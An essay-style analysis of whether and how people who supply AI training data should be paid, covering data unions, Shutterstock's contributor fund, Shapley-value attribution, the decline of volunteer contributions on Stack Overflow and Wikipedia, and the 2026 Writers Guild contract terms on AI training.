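Many people find it odd to call scrolling or searching labor. In *Is Data Labor?* (Business Ethics Quarterly, 2025), Jonker tries to explain why. People usually give work priority over other activities. Jonker imagines Joti, an investment analyst who relaxes by playing the video game Call of Duty and says she is too busy to come to dinner. Her spouse can reply that she is only playing a game. Johan is doing the same thing in the game, but he plays professionally. His spouse can complain that he works at dinner time, but cannot say that he isn't busy.

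People also tend to think that work takes effort and therefore deserves pay and recognition. Most data takes little effort to produce, so by this view the people who produce it have little claim to either. A professor who looks up an article is working for the university, but few would say the professor is also working for the search engine. The objection is weaker for some other contributions. Writing a careful correction of a chatbot's answer clearly takes effort, unlike having a phone record one's location.

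The best reply, which Jonker also gives, is that labor law protects workers mainly because they bargain from a weak position. Most people have to sell their labor, and an employer can usually do without one worker more easily than the worker can do without the job. The contract also leaves the employer much discretion. Users are in a similar position. Nearly everyone online gives up data, a platform loses little when one user leaves, and its terms often let it reuse the data for purposes nobody has thought of yet. If weak bargaining power justifies unions for workers, it may justify them for users too, whether or not scrolling is work. In *Are We Horses?* (2026), Kim and Vincent call such activity a "thin form of labor", but they think fair terms matter more than who owns the data.

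This reply seems right, although losing a social network is rarely as serious as losing a salary. But it is a stronger argument for giving users a right to bargain than for paying them a wage. Users with more power might prefer stricter limits on how companies use their data, or a better free service, to a few cents a year.

Jonker also doubts that competition would be a remedy, arguing that a platform with many rivals would still have no reason to fear losing a single user, so users would need to act together in any case. In a data strike, unlike a factory strike, the company can keep using what it has already collected. Jonker concludes that strikers would need a legal right to have their data erased, and regulators who stop companies from using models trained on it.

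### Whether a wage would help anyone else

A wage for data goes to the person who contributes it. In the earlier example of Ana and Beth, if the law required the platform to pay each seller the full value of what her data adds, Ana would receive 0.905 and would sell, because she loses only 0.25 in privacy. Beth's data would add 0.349 to what the platform can learn from Ana's, which is less than the 0.444 Beth would lose by selling, so she would keep it. Ana would end up 0.655 ahead instead of 0.203 behind, but Beth would still lose 0.81. Total surplus would rise from −0.313 to −0.155, because the platform would no longer buy Beth's data to push down Ana's price. A union consisting only of people like Ana would have no reason to consider Beth's loss, and higher pay would make its members more willing to sell.

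When a contribution benefits others, a wage helps but is not enough. It would persuade the nurse in the earlier example to write another file if she would do so for less than the file is worth to the developer, but it would not reflect the larger benefit to patients.

Illustrators could end up worse off if only some of them earn a wage. When a developer pays for new drawings, it has more data to train its model on, and the illustrators it did not hire may lose commissions sooner. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) recommends organizations that bargain for whole groups of information producers. These organizations could compensate many of the people who would otherwise lose out, provided they divide the money among everyone in the trade and not only those whose work the developer wants.

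The effect of paying users for ratings depends on what the developer pays for. If it wants feedback that helps keep people using the product, paying will get it more of that feedback, including from users who like flattery. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues suggest that a union could certify the quality of its members' data, but this would raise members' pay only if the union certified what the buyer counts as quality.

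## A creators' fund and how to divide it

Many data deals pay nothing to the people who made the material. But in October 2022 Shutterstock, which licenses photographs, videos and music, announced an expanded partnership with OpenAI and a fund to pay contributors for their part in AI datasets (Shutterstock, 2022).

### What Shutterstock pays for

Shutterstock's Contributor Fund gets its income from sales of datasets to companies that train models and from sales of pictures that customers generate with the site's AI tools. Each dataset combines pictures or other media with keywords and descriptions. According to Shutterstock (2024), contributors earn an average royalty of 20 percent on data licences, and each person's share depends on how much of their content and metadata is in the datasets sold.

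Suppose a developer pays $1 million for a dataset of 10 million pictures. Contributors would get $200,000, or 2 cents a picture, so a photographer with 1,000 pictures would earn $20. Actual payments may have been smaller. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reports an estimate by a contributor named Kneschke that the median payment was $0.0069 an image, or about $7 for 1,000. Kneschke multiplied this by the 615 million images in Shutterstock's library to get about $4.24 million. That total is very rough, because a median can be far from the average and many of the images may not have been in any dataset.

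Since January 2023, contributors have been able to opt out of future datasets, but Shutterstock reports that only about 1 percent have done so. The low rate is weak evidence that contributors like the terms, because a photographer who opts out gives up the payment, and the buyer can probably find a similar picture by somebody else.

Paying by volume is cheap to administer, but the payment doesn't depend on whether a picture improved the model. Fifty nearly identical photographs of the same salad in the dataset earn fifty times as much as one photograph of a rare road sign. To pay people for what they add, a fund needs a way to measure it.

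### Two ways to measure a contribution

Suppose a developer is training a model to recognize road signs. Photographers A and B have taken nearly the same pictures of city streets, while C has pictures of country roads. The developer trains the model on each combination of their pictures and tests it. With no pictures, the model scores zero.

| Pictures used | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 60 |
| B | 60 |
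| C | 30 |
| A and B | 62 |
| A and C | 90 |
| B and C | 90 |
| A, B and C | 92 |

The simplest measure is a person's marginal contribution, which is how much the score falls when they are left out. Without A the score falls from 92 to 90, so A gets 2 points, and so does B. Without C it falls to 62, so C gets 30. These add up to 34, which leaves 58 points unassigned because A and B can largely substitute for each other.

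The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this by averaging over every order in which the contributors could arrive. A adds 60 points when arriving before B and 2 when arriving after B. Each happens in three of the six possible orders, so A's value is 31. B's is also 31, and C's is 30 because C adds 30 in every order. The general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

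Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ contributors and $v(S)$ is the score with only the contributions of group $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of these properties. The values add up to the full score. People who would add the same amount to any group get the same value. Someone who never adds anything gets zero. If several scores are added together, a person's value for the total is the sum of their values for the separate scores.

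If the three photographers had supplied equal numbers of pictures, Shutterstock's rule would have credited each with 30.7 points, very close to their Shapley values. But if a fourth photographer had supplied the same number of pictures, all of them useless, the rule would have given that photographer a quarter of the money, despite a Shapley value of zero.

### Bargaining alone and together

Suppose each point is worth $1 to the developer. If A asks for more than $2, the developer can drop A and keep B, so A can't get more than $2 alone, and neither can B. The same effect lowered the prices that Ana and Beth received for their data. But if A and B withdraw together, the score falls from 92 to 30, so they could ask for as much as $62. C has nothing to gain by joining them, because C's own withdrawal already costs the developer $30.

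A and B lose most of this leverage if someone with similar pictures stays out of the agreement. Suppose a third street photographer, D, would add 2 points if A and B also supply their pictures, but 60 if they don't. If A and B withdraw and D stays, the developer loses only 4 points, and D can ask for up to $60 instead of $2. D therefore has a strong reason not to join them.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* recommends that researchers estimate the value of data to help both sides negotiate. The example suggests estimating it for groups as well as individuals. If researchers left out only one person at a time, A and B would conclude that their pictures were worth $4 in total.

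The Shapley value gives the photographers the whole $92 and leaves nothing for the developer, who paid for the training, so it does not predict what the photographers would get by bargaining. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, suggest including the developer as another contributor, without whom the data earns nothing. In the example, the developer would then get $55.67, C $15, and A and B $10.67 each. If A and B acted as a single contributor, they would get $31 between them instead of $21.33.

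### Royalties for AI-generated work

Wang, Deng and colleagues want copyright owners to earn a royalty whenever a user pays for an AI-generated work. Their score is based on the probability that a model trained on a group's works would produce exactly that work, compared with a model trained only on works in the public domain:

$$v(S) = \log \frac{p_S(x)}{p_{\emptyset}(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the generated work. They calculate each owner's Shapley value, replace negative values with zero and divide by the total, so that the shares add up to one.

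To test the method, they trained an image model on paintings by other artists and then trained it further on different combinations of works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The largest share generally went to the painter whose style the new picture resembled. In a similar test with text, abstracts of medical papers had the highest value for producing another medical abstract. A collection of European Parliament proceedings had a negative value, probably because much of it is not in English.

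The shares can mislead when nobody's work mattered much, because each is a fraction of the total contribution, however small that total is. Wang, Deng and colleagues had a model generate Coca-Cola and DHL logos, although the copyrighted logos in its training data came from four other brands. The four brands' shares were nearly equal, which the researchers consider a good result because no brand got a disproportionate share. But each brand would collect about a quarter of the royalty for a logo that had little to do with it.

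An owner can also cheat by supplying the same works under two names. If A did this in the road-sign example, A's total would rise from 31 points to 40.67, and B's would fall from 31 to 21.33. Wang, Deng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work.

The biggest practical obstacle is the amount of training required. With *n* owners there are $2^n$ combinations, each needing its own model, so four owners require 16 models and twenty require more than a million. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) reduces the work by sampling 64 random orders and training smaller stand-in models. Wang, Deng and colleagues expect their method to work best with a handful of owners, so it might divide money among a few picture agencies, but not among hundreds of thousands of photographers.

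### Measuring contributions during training

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining altogether. A model learns in many small steps. At each step, every text in the current batch pushes the model's parameters in a certain direction, given by the text's gradient. The method compares that push with the one that would help the model predict a validation text, which the developer has to choose in advance. The credit that a training text *z* earns at step *t* is approximately

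$$\eta_t \; g_t(z) \cdot g_t(v)$$

Here $g_t(z)$ and $g_t(v)$ are the gradients of the training text *z* and the validation text *v* at that step, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The credit is positive if the two texts push the model in similar directions and negative if they push it in opposite directions. A text's score is the sum of its credits over the whole run.

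This works because a single step changes the model very little, so the effects of the texts nearly add up. When effects add up, each text's Shapley value is its own effect. But near-duplicates in the same batch don't reduce each other's credit. A more exact version corrects for this with a term for interactions between texts in a batch.

The simple version takes about as long as ordinary training, and its estimates of what a single step changed were generally off by less than 10 percent. The more exact version takes about twice as long, and its estimates were generally off by less than 4 percent. Wang, Mittal and colleagues tried both versions on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using text from a public collection called the Pile. About 16 percent of the texts had negative values. After removing them, the researchers needed about 25 percent fewer steps to train the model to the same level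 of error.

They also had GPT-4 write new texts on topics similar to a training text's. The training text ranked about 142nd out of 320,000 by its contribution to predicting the new texts, while a method based on shared words ranked it below 20,000th. They conclude that owners deserve payment even when a model's output looks nothing like their work. But we can't work out from a high rank how much money is due, and the amount could be tiny when so many texts share the credit.

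The original method assumes a simple training rule called stochastic gradient descent, but most developers use rules such as Adam, which adjusts each update using earlier ones. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated Shapley values by retraining a model under both rules and found almost no correlation between the two sets of values (0.06). A writer's payment could therefore change drastically because of a technical choice unrelated to the writing. Their version for Adam had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual effects of single training steps and kept about 95 percent of normal training speed. The largest model they used had 124 million parameters.

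Predicting the effect on a whole training run is harder. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of removing one text from one training step, rather than the text's Shapley value. They tested the estimates by removing the text and repeating the rest of the training. The rank correlation between estimates and results, where 1 would mean that both put the texts in the same order, was between 0.73 and 0.84 for GPT-2 and between 0.28 and 0.67 for Meta's larger Llama 3.2-1B. The estimates were less accurate at higher learning rates and, in tests on small image models, when more training followed the removal.

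*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that can calculate such scores for models with 110 billion parameters on four graphics processors. But that calculation covered only 512 passages, or about 262,000 tokens, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on at least 38 million times as much text. The paper checks scores against actual retraining only for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Model size is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, but it is still unclear whether the scores would be accurate enough to use in paying people for their part in a full training run.

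### What the score leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate method would pay only for what the score measures. Suppose a doctor supplies conversations in which she tells patients that she isn't sure and refers them to a specialist. If the score is the number of correct answers on a medical exam, a model gains nothing by admitting uncertainty, since a guess is sometimes right. The doctor's Shapley value could easily be zero or negative, even if her conversations would prevent harm to patients. Data that teaches a model to keep a stranger's address private would also earn nothing for doing so under this score.

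The royalty scheme has a similar weakness. It rewards whoever made an output more likely, whatever that output is. If a user pays for a dishonest product review, the royalty goes to the owners whose writing helped the model produce it.

Researchers can also calculate such scores for preference feedback. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a method that puts one example in a model's prompt and measures how much this helps the model predict the answer to a similar example. In HH-RLHF, a collection of human preference judgments, the answer is the response a person preferred. A judgment therefore scores well if it helps predict other people's judgments. If most raters like flattery, a rater who marks it down will probably score badly.

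A fund could add a second score, since Shapley values for separate scores can be added. If the doctor's value were 0 on the exam and 20 on a test of admitting uncertainty, and the fund weighted the two equally, she would get 20. But somebody has to design a good test of honesty and decide how much it counts. If the developer decides, it will probably favor scores that track its revenue.

### How paying creators can cost them their sales

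Payments for training data can also affect the market in which creators sell their own work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells creators' pictures alongside AI-generated ones. The payment rule in the model is inspired by Shutterstock's fund.

Two creators, L and H, make pictures, and H's are of higher quality. Consumers' tastes are spread evenly along a line, with L's style at one end and H's at the other. The further a creator's style is from a consumer's taste, the less the consumer values that creator's pictures. An AI trained on both creators' pictures can match any taste exactly. If one creator leaves, she withdraws her pictures from training, and the AI's quality falls. The further a consumer's taste is from the remaining creator's style, the more effort the consumer then has to put into prompting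 the AI.

The platform first decides whether to offer AI and whether to pay for training data. It then sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Next, the creators decide whether to stay, which has a fixed cost, and then consumers choose what to buy. Creators always receive a percentage of their own sales. If the platform doesn't pay for training data, creators must allow training to sell there, and the platform keeps all the AI revenue. If it does pay, creators can refuse, and those who contribute split the same percentage of AI revenue equally.

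The table applies the paper's formulas to values from an illustration by Luo and colleagues, scaled to 1,000 consumers. L's picture is worth $4 and H's is worth $7 to a consumer whose taste it fits perfectly. The AI picture is worth $5.50 to everyone. Creators receive 30 percent of revenue, and staying on the platform costs L $52 and H $90.

| | Before AI | AI, creators unpaid for data | AI, creators paid for data |
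|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| L's buyers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| H's buyers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI buyers | – | 602 | 925 |
| L's net income | $52 | $0 | $712 |
| H's net income | $260 | $277 | $814 |
| Platform's profit | $1,059 | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Consumers' gain | $981 | $621 | $28 |
| Total surplus | $2,352 | $5,187 | $5,443 |

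Without compensation, the platform keeps $5.50 from each AI sale but only $2.46 from each sale of a creator's picture, so it would like to raise the price of creators' pictures to get more people to choose AI. But L is only just covering her costs. If the price went up, she would lose too many sales and leave. The platform would then lose her training data and earn less than it did before it offered AI, so it keeps the price at $3.51.

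With compensation, L receives $763 from AI revenue and will stay even if nobody buys her pictures. The platform no longer needs to protect her sales, so it raises the price to $6.25. Although the AI picture is no better or cheaper than before, all of L's customers switch to it, and H keeps only the 75 customers whose taste is closest to her own style.

Both creators still end up better off. Consumers lose almost everything they gained from the market, because the remaining buyers of H's pictures pay more and the price of an AI picture equals its full value to the buyer. Total surplus rises by about 5 percent, since more people get a picture that suits them exactly. The platform earns $400 less, so it would pay for data only if the law required it. But if the creators' costs were high enough, it would choose to pay, because keeping L through sales would require a much lower price.

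As AI improves, the gap between the two arrangements grows. Without compensation, the platform charges more for AI pictures but leaves the creators' prices and sales unchanged. With compensation, it also raises the price of creators' pictures. Once an AI picture is as good as one of H's, nobody buys from either creator, and both earn money only from payments for training data.

### Prompting effort and unequal shares

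Luo and colleagues also consider the case where prompting takes some effort even when the AI has learned from both creators. Moderate effort doesn't change the result. In the example, L gets some buyers back only if the effort costs a consumer more than about $3.62, which is two thirds of what the AI picture is worth. At $5.50, the AI earns nothing. If the two creators differ more in quality, the AI payments may stop covering L's costs before she regains any buyers, but Luo and colleagues do not work out what happens in that case.

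They also consider dividing the AI money according to how much each creator's pictures improve the AI's quality. If a picture's effect on the AI is proportional to its quality, this moves $208 from L to H in the example. Prices and sales stay the same, so L still has no buyers. But if L's pictures added only about a tenth as much to the AI's quality as the model normally assumes, her payment would no longer cover the cost of staying, whereas under equal shares she would stay however little they added.

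The choice of score matters here too. At the prices in the example, the AI would earn nothing if either creator's pictures were missing, because consumers would have to put more effort into prompting it. A Shapley value based on AI revenue would therefore divide the money equally, even if L's pictures added almost nothing to quality.

### Whether the result would hold on a real platform

The result depends on whether creators can take their training data with them when they leave. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a platform with permanent rights to old pictures would have less reason to protect creators' sales, even without compensation. Shutterstock's opt-out covers only future datasets, so its contributors may not gain much leverage by leaving. They could still withhold new work, as some volunteer contributors to other sites have done.

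With only two creators in the model, each matters much more than a typical photographer does. On a platform with hundreds of thousands of contributors, many are like A and B, in that the developer would lose almost nothing if either one left alone. Such a platform would already have little reason to protect any one person's sales, so paying for data might displace fewer creators than the model suggests. The payments would probably be much smaller than L's $712, too. At the 2023 median of $0.0069 an image, a photographer would need more than 100,000 images in datasets to earn that much.

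The model also assumes that the platform charges the same price for both creators' pictures and that the AI can't earn anything without their data. The second assumption may not hold where a general-purpose model already produces good pictures.

Finally, the AI learns from the same pictures in both arrangements, so we can't use the model to determine whether paying creators would improve the training data. Equal shares would probably give creators a weak incentive to improve their work. If L's pictures got worse and AI revenue fell by $100, the creators' share would fall by $30, and L would lose only $15 of that.

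## Volunteer contributions to Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and Unsplash

Much of the text that models learn from comes from people who expected no payment, such as Wikipedia editors and the programmers who answer strangers' questions on Stack Overflow, unlike Shutterstock's contributors, who upload pictures to earn money. Suppose a programmer spends 20 minutes explaining how to fix a common error and saves 300 later readers 10 minutes each. The readers save 50 hours in total and pay nothing. Economists call such an answer a public good because it is nonrival (one person's use doesn't reduce another's) and the site keeps nobody out.

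People tend to supply too little of a public good because they can enjoy it without contributing. Volunteers partly make up for this because they like to be useful or recognized, and these motives usually depend on having readers. In October 2005, the Chinese government blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia on the mainland. The economists Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found that contributors outside the mainland, who could still edit, then cut their contributions by more than 40 percent on average.

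A chatbot trained on a programmer's Stack Overflow answer can give the same help without sending the user to the site. The user benefits by getting the answer in seconds. But if her problem is new, she no longer posts a question about it, and the next person with that problem finds nothing. She has no reason to take that person's loss into account.

### The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with those on four similar sites from January 2022 to May 2023. Two of the sites were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was bad at then. The other two were Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, and the Russian version of Stack Overflow, chosen because OpenAI did not officially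 offer ChatGPT in China or Russia. Anything that affected all five sites, such as a holiday, should not affect the comparison.

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the comparison sites, posting was down 15 percent on average over the period and about 25 percent by the end. The true effect was probably larger, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions on ChatGPT.

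Stack Overflow lost contributions from experienced users as well as easy questions from beginners. First-time posters wrote about 8 percent less than the comparison predicted, people with more than 100 earlier posts about 15 percent less, and those in between about 22 percent less. The votes on posts hardly changed. Experienced users cut back mainly on answers, perhaps because fewer people were there to read them. Posts fell most for widely used languages such as Python, on which ChatGPT had the most training material.

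Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, too found that activity on Stack Overflow fell, by roughly 20 percent within 15 weeks. They note that chatbots could also have helped such sites by making it easier for members to answer each other. Unlike del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, they estimate that new users cut back sharply.

All of this now describes only the start of the decline. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these totals from the site's public database:

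| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the peak) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Stack Overflow received 969 new questions in September 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*. That is less than 1 percent of the number in November 2022. Monthly counts are rough (for June 2026, PPC Land reports 1,076 and Cornelißen 1,705), but the decline is not in doubt.

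Chatbots are very likely the main cause of the decline, but it is harder to say how much of it is due to AI. Researchers can't extend the original comparison, because later models are good at mathematics and people in Russia and China can use some of them. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the decline began long before chatbots and that a moderators' strike in 2023 also disrupted the site. But weekly posts took about six years to fall from 110,000 to 60,000, then fell by another 20,000 in six months. The share of developers who use AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

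Stack Overflow rejects claims that it is dead. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's senior vice president of community, who argues that people now get knowledge differently but that the knowledge itself has not disappeared. This is true of the roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers already on the site, but they don't help with problems that have only recently come up.

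### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia seems to have held up much better. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, studied 2,206 popular English articles that editors had created since January 2020. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT in 2023, write an encyclopedia article under each title. They classed a Wikipedia article as similar if its similarity to GPT-3.5's version was above the median, on the theory that readers could easily use ChatGPT instead. They then compared similar and dissimilar articles in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release.

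In their first six months, similar articles lost about 29,000 views a month relative to dissimilar ones. They also lost about 7 edits a month, but this estimate is not clearly different from zero, and the effect on edits disappears for articles older than ten months.

The loss was relative, because activity on similar articles hardly changed while dissimilar articles became more active. Nearly all of these young articles date from after September 2021, when GPT-3.5's training data ended, so the dissimilar group probably contains more articles about recent events. A year of unusually absorbing news could explain part of the gap. Lyu and colleagues mention an earlier study by Reeves, Yin and Simperl that found no significant drop in activity across Wikipedia as a whole.

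More recent figures do point to a loss of readers. PPC Land reports that human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8 percent over a year, but total visits rose because of automated crawlers, which use the servers but don't edit or donate. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) reports a decline of 6.1 percent, while ChatGPT's monthly traffic grew by 13 percent.

Stack Overflow and Wikipedia probably differ because Stack Overflow depends on people asking questions, which they can now ask a chatbot instead. A Wikipedia editor can write an article without anyone asking for it. If Wikipedia loses editors, it will probably lose them more slowly, as they notice that fewer people read their work.

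### Photographers who found their work in a training dataset

People may also stop contributing because they object to how others use their work. Photographers on Unsplash let anyone use their pictures for free. In the summer of 2020, before image generators were drawing viewers away from photographers, the site released a dataset of 25,000 pictures that companies could use to train AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with those whose work was not.

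Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* reports that after the release, photographers in the dataset uploaded around 40 percent fewer new pictures than comparable photographers outside it and were significantly more likely to leave the site. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. Professionals and people with many pictures in the dataset reacted most. The difference between the two groups grew after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available. The photographers don't seem to have moved their pictures to Instagram, where their activity did not change significantly.

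The researchers estimate that over three years the release reduced the variety of new pictures on Unsplash by about 4 percent and increased repetition by 2.5 percent. These effects are much smaller than 40 percent, presumably because most contributors had nothing in the dataset. But if some of those contributors also held back, fearing their pictures would be next, the comparison understates the reaction.

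### Whether payment would bring contributors back

Nobody asked the photographers for their reasons, so it isn't clear whether money would have kept them. Those in the dataset were three times as likely as others to join Unsplash+, which pays contributors and bars AI training on their pictures. Either feature could have attracted them. Professionals reacted more strongly, which suggests that money mattered to some.

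Paying volunteers can make them less willing to contribute. In an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, students collected for charity door to door. Those promised 1 percent of what they raised collected about a third less than those promised nothing, and even those promised 10 percent collected slightly less. In 2008, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson reported that offering Swedes about $7 to become blood donors reduced the share of women who were willing from 52 percent to 30 percent, though the share recovered fully if they could give the money to charity. The offer had no significant effect on men.

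However, in 2013 Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of rewards such as gift cards at real blood drives and found that 18 of 19 rewards increased donations. The findings are compatible if rewards work when they are large enough to matter or when people take them as thanks, and fail when they look like a very low wage.

Most payments for training data would look like a very low wage. At Shutterstock's median payment per image, a programmer would get less than a cent for 20 minutes' work. Recognition may motivate volunteers more than such payments. On the German-language Wikipedia, Jana Gallus found that a purely symbolic award made newcomers about 20 percent more likely to keep editing the following month.

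Paying for each answer would also attract people who paste in a chatbot's text. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk already use ChatGPT for their paid tasks. A site's volunteers would then have to spend time finding the chatbot-written answers.

Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, is more hopeful that supply can hold up. In this theoretical model, volunteers contribute to a public good, and an AI trained on their work adds similar contributions. People then have more reason to supply the contributions that take more effort, and overall quality rises. But the model assumes that the AI's work is added to the public good. ChatGPT answers one user at a time, and Stack Overflow banned posts written by ChatGPT within about a week of its release. In the first six months, experts posted less and votes stayed much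 the same, so there was also little sign of the predicted shift. Amir (2026), in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, reports newer research in which experts were still leaving.

### Paying people or funding the site

Money can also go to the site to pay for servers, search and moderation. Nobody then has to price individual answers, and volunteers can keep donating their time. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* describes how the US government funded basic research during the Cold War because markets gave too little incentive to produce it. A similar argument supports grants for public reference sites.

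Stack Overflow sells data licences to AI companies, and the income goes to the company, which the investment group Prosus bought for $1.8 billion in 2021, rather than to contributors. The company can't charge much for the text alone, because contributors' posts carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. Wikipedia's articles carry a similar licence, but a nonprofit foundation runs the site, mostly on donations. The foundation sells companies fast, reliable access through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise, while the articles stay free for everyone. The income can cover some of the cost of serving AI developers, but none of it goes to paying editors.

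Neither kind of income brings back the missing questions. A payment would have to reward publication to do that. A chatbot developer could let users post their solved problems on a public site, with private details removed, and pay the site to have somebody check the answers. If an answer saves later readers 50 hours, it is worth spending a few dollars to check it. But the developer's rivals could train on the answer too, so the developer would probably not pay unless the law required it.

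### What training loses when answers are private

In 2024 del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned that chatbots might limit their own progress by reducing the supply of text they learn from. So far, models have kept getting better at programming. Developers can train on text from other models, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, and can check much of the code by running it. They also have their users' chats, though feedback from those has its own problems.

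Correction by other people is harder to replace. A wrong answer on Stack Overflow can attract downvotes, a critical comment and a better answer from a stranger. Years later, somebody may add that the method no longer works. A model can learn from the mistake and the correction together. In a chat, only the person who needed help sees the answer, and she may not know enough to judge it. For example, she may well thank the chatbot for code that runs but has a security hole.

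Votes on Stack Overflow bear on a model's conduct as well as its accuracy. When a programmer asks how to store passwords in plain text, the most useful public reply is "don't", and other readers can vote for it even if the person asking is annoyed. Because the votes include other people's judgments, they come closer to what everyone affected could endorse, though they still fall far short of that standard. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49 percent of which were closed, ignored or given negative scores without explanation, so a model that copied the site's manners would be unpleasant to talk to.

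Access also changes, because anyone can download Stack Overflow's posts (del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worked with 58 million of them), but only OpenAI holds the full record of ChatGPT's conversations. OpenAI has good privacy reasons not to publish them, but it also has the incentive to hoard data that Jones and Tonetti describe. Newcomers who want to train a rival model, and researchers who want to check what a model learned, are left with a public archive that increasingly describes old tools.

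Something similar may be happening on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss their code. *Coding Alone?* followed the same people over time and found that the link between their output and their participation in public reviews and comments has weakened. Exchanges between people from different projects fell less than other exchanges. The study treats reliance on AI as a plausible explanation but did not measure it directly.

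## The Hollywood writers' attempt to bargain over AI training

No AI developer has to negotiate with a programmer who stops posting on Stack Overflow, but Hollywood's screenwriters bargain collectively. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) negotiates for them with the major studios every few years, and its members went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. In 2026 the guild tried to get writers paid when studios let developers train AI on their scripts.

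### What the writers asked for and what they got

According to Fortune (2023), the 2023 contract did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they owned, but writers kept the right to claim that such training exploited their work. The studios had wanted to put off the whole subject of AI until 2026.

In March 2026 the guild released a list of demands that 97 percent of its members supported, according to Davies's *SAG-AFTRA extends contract negotiations as WGA finalizes demands*. The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI* quotes the screenwriter John August, who sat on the negotiating committee, as wanting "some payment for training and AI outputs based on our work". August compared this payment to the residuals that writers already receive when a studio reuses their work, for example by showing a series abroad.

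The new contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and includes no such payment. Under the memorandum of agreement published by the WGA (2026), a studio must notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' material for training an AI system. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The studio has to attend but doesn't have to pay. Neither the memorandum nor the WGA's summary for members bans unpaid training on scripts, although some news sites reported that the contract does.

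Even the duty to give notice applies only if the developer pays the studio, is not affiliated with it, and uses the material to train a commercial system open to the public. The contract covers production companies owned by Amazon and Apple, but they could pass scripts to AI teams in their own corporate groups without telling the guild. A studio that trained a model only for its own staff wouldn't have to tell the guild either.

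It is also unclear whether the notice requirement covers films and series. The memorandum mentions only "literary material", which normally means scripts and similar writing. The guild's summary includes the productions based on those scripts, but states that the memorandum prevails if the two differ. A studio might therefore argue that it can license footage without notifying the guild. The memorandum also sets no deadline for notice, so the guild may learn of a licence only after the studio has signed it.

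Notice still helps the guild, since it can't ask for a share of a deal it doesn't know about. But a studio can insist on confidentiality, which may prevent the guild from using that studio's price in talks with another.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also negotiated AI terms in 2026. The law firm Jackson Lewis contrasts the actors' broader rules on AI use, consent, compensation and oversight with the writers' focus on transparency about training data. Such rules may be easier for actors to enforce than for writers, because people can recognize a face or voice in AI output, while the influence of one script is hard to detect.

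### Who owns the scripts

August conceded that "the companies own the copyrights on this material". When a studio employs a screenwriter, US law usually treats the studio as the script's author, and a writer who sells a finished script normally transfers the copyright. The writers therefore can't refuse an AI licence for scripts they have already delivered and can only withhold future work.

That is a serious threat, because studios need new scripts. But the guild has to use the same threat for all its demands, and in 2026 funding its health plan was more urgent than its demand over AI training. The plan's cost had risen by 13 percent a year since 2019, while the number of writing jobs had fallen. The WGA expects the new contract to bring the health fund at least $321 million more over four years, with $280 million in new money from the companies and the rest from a fund for parental leave.

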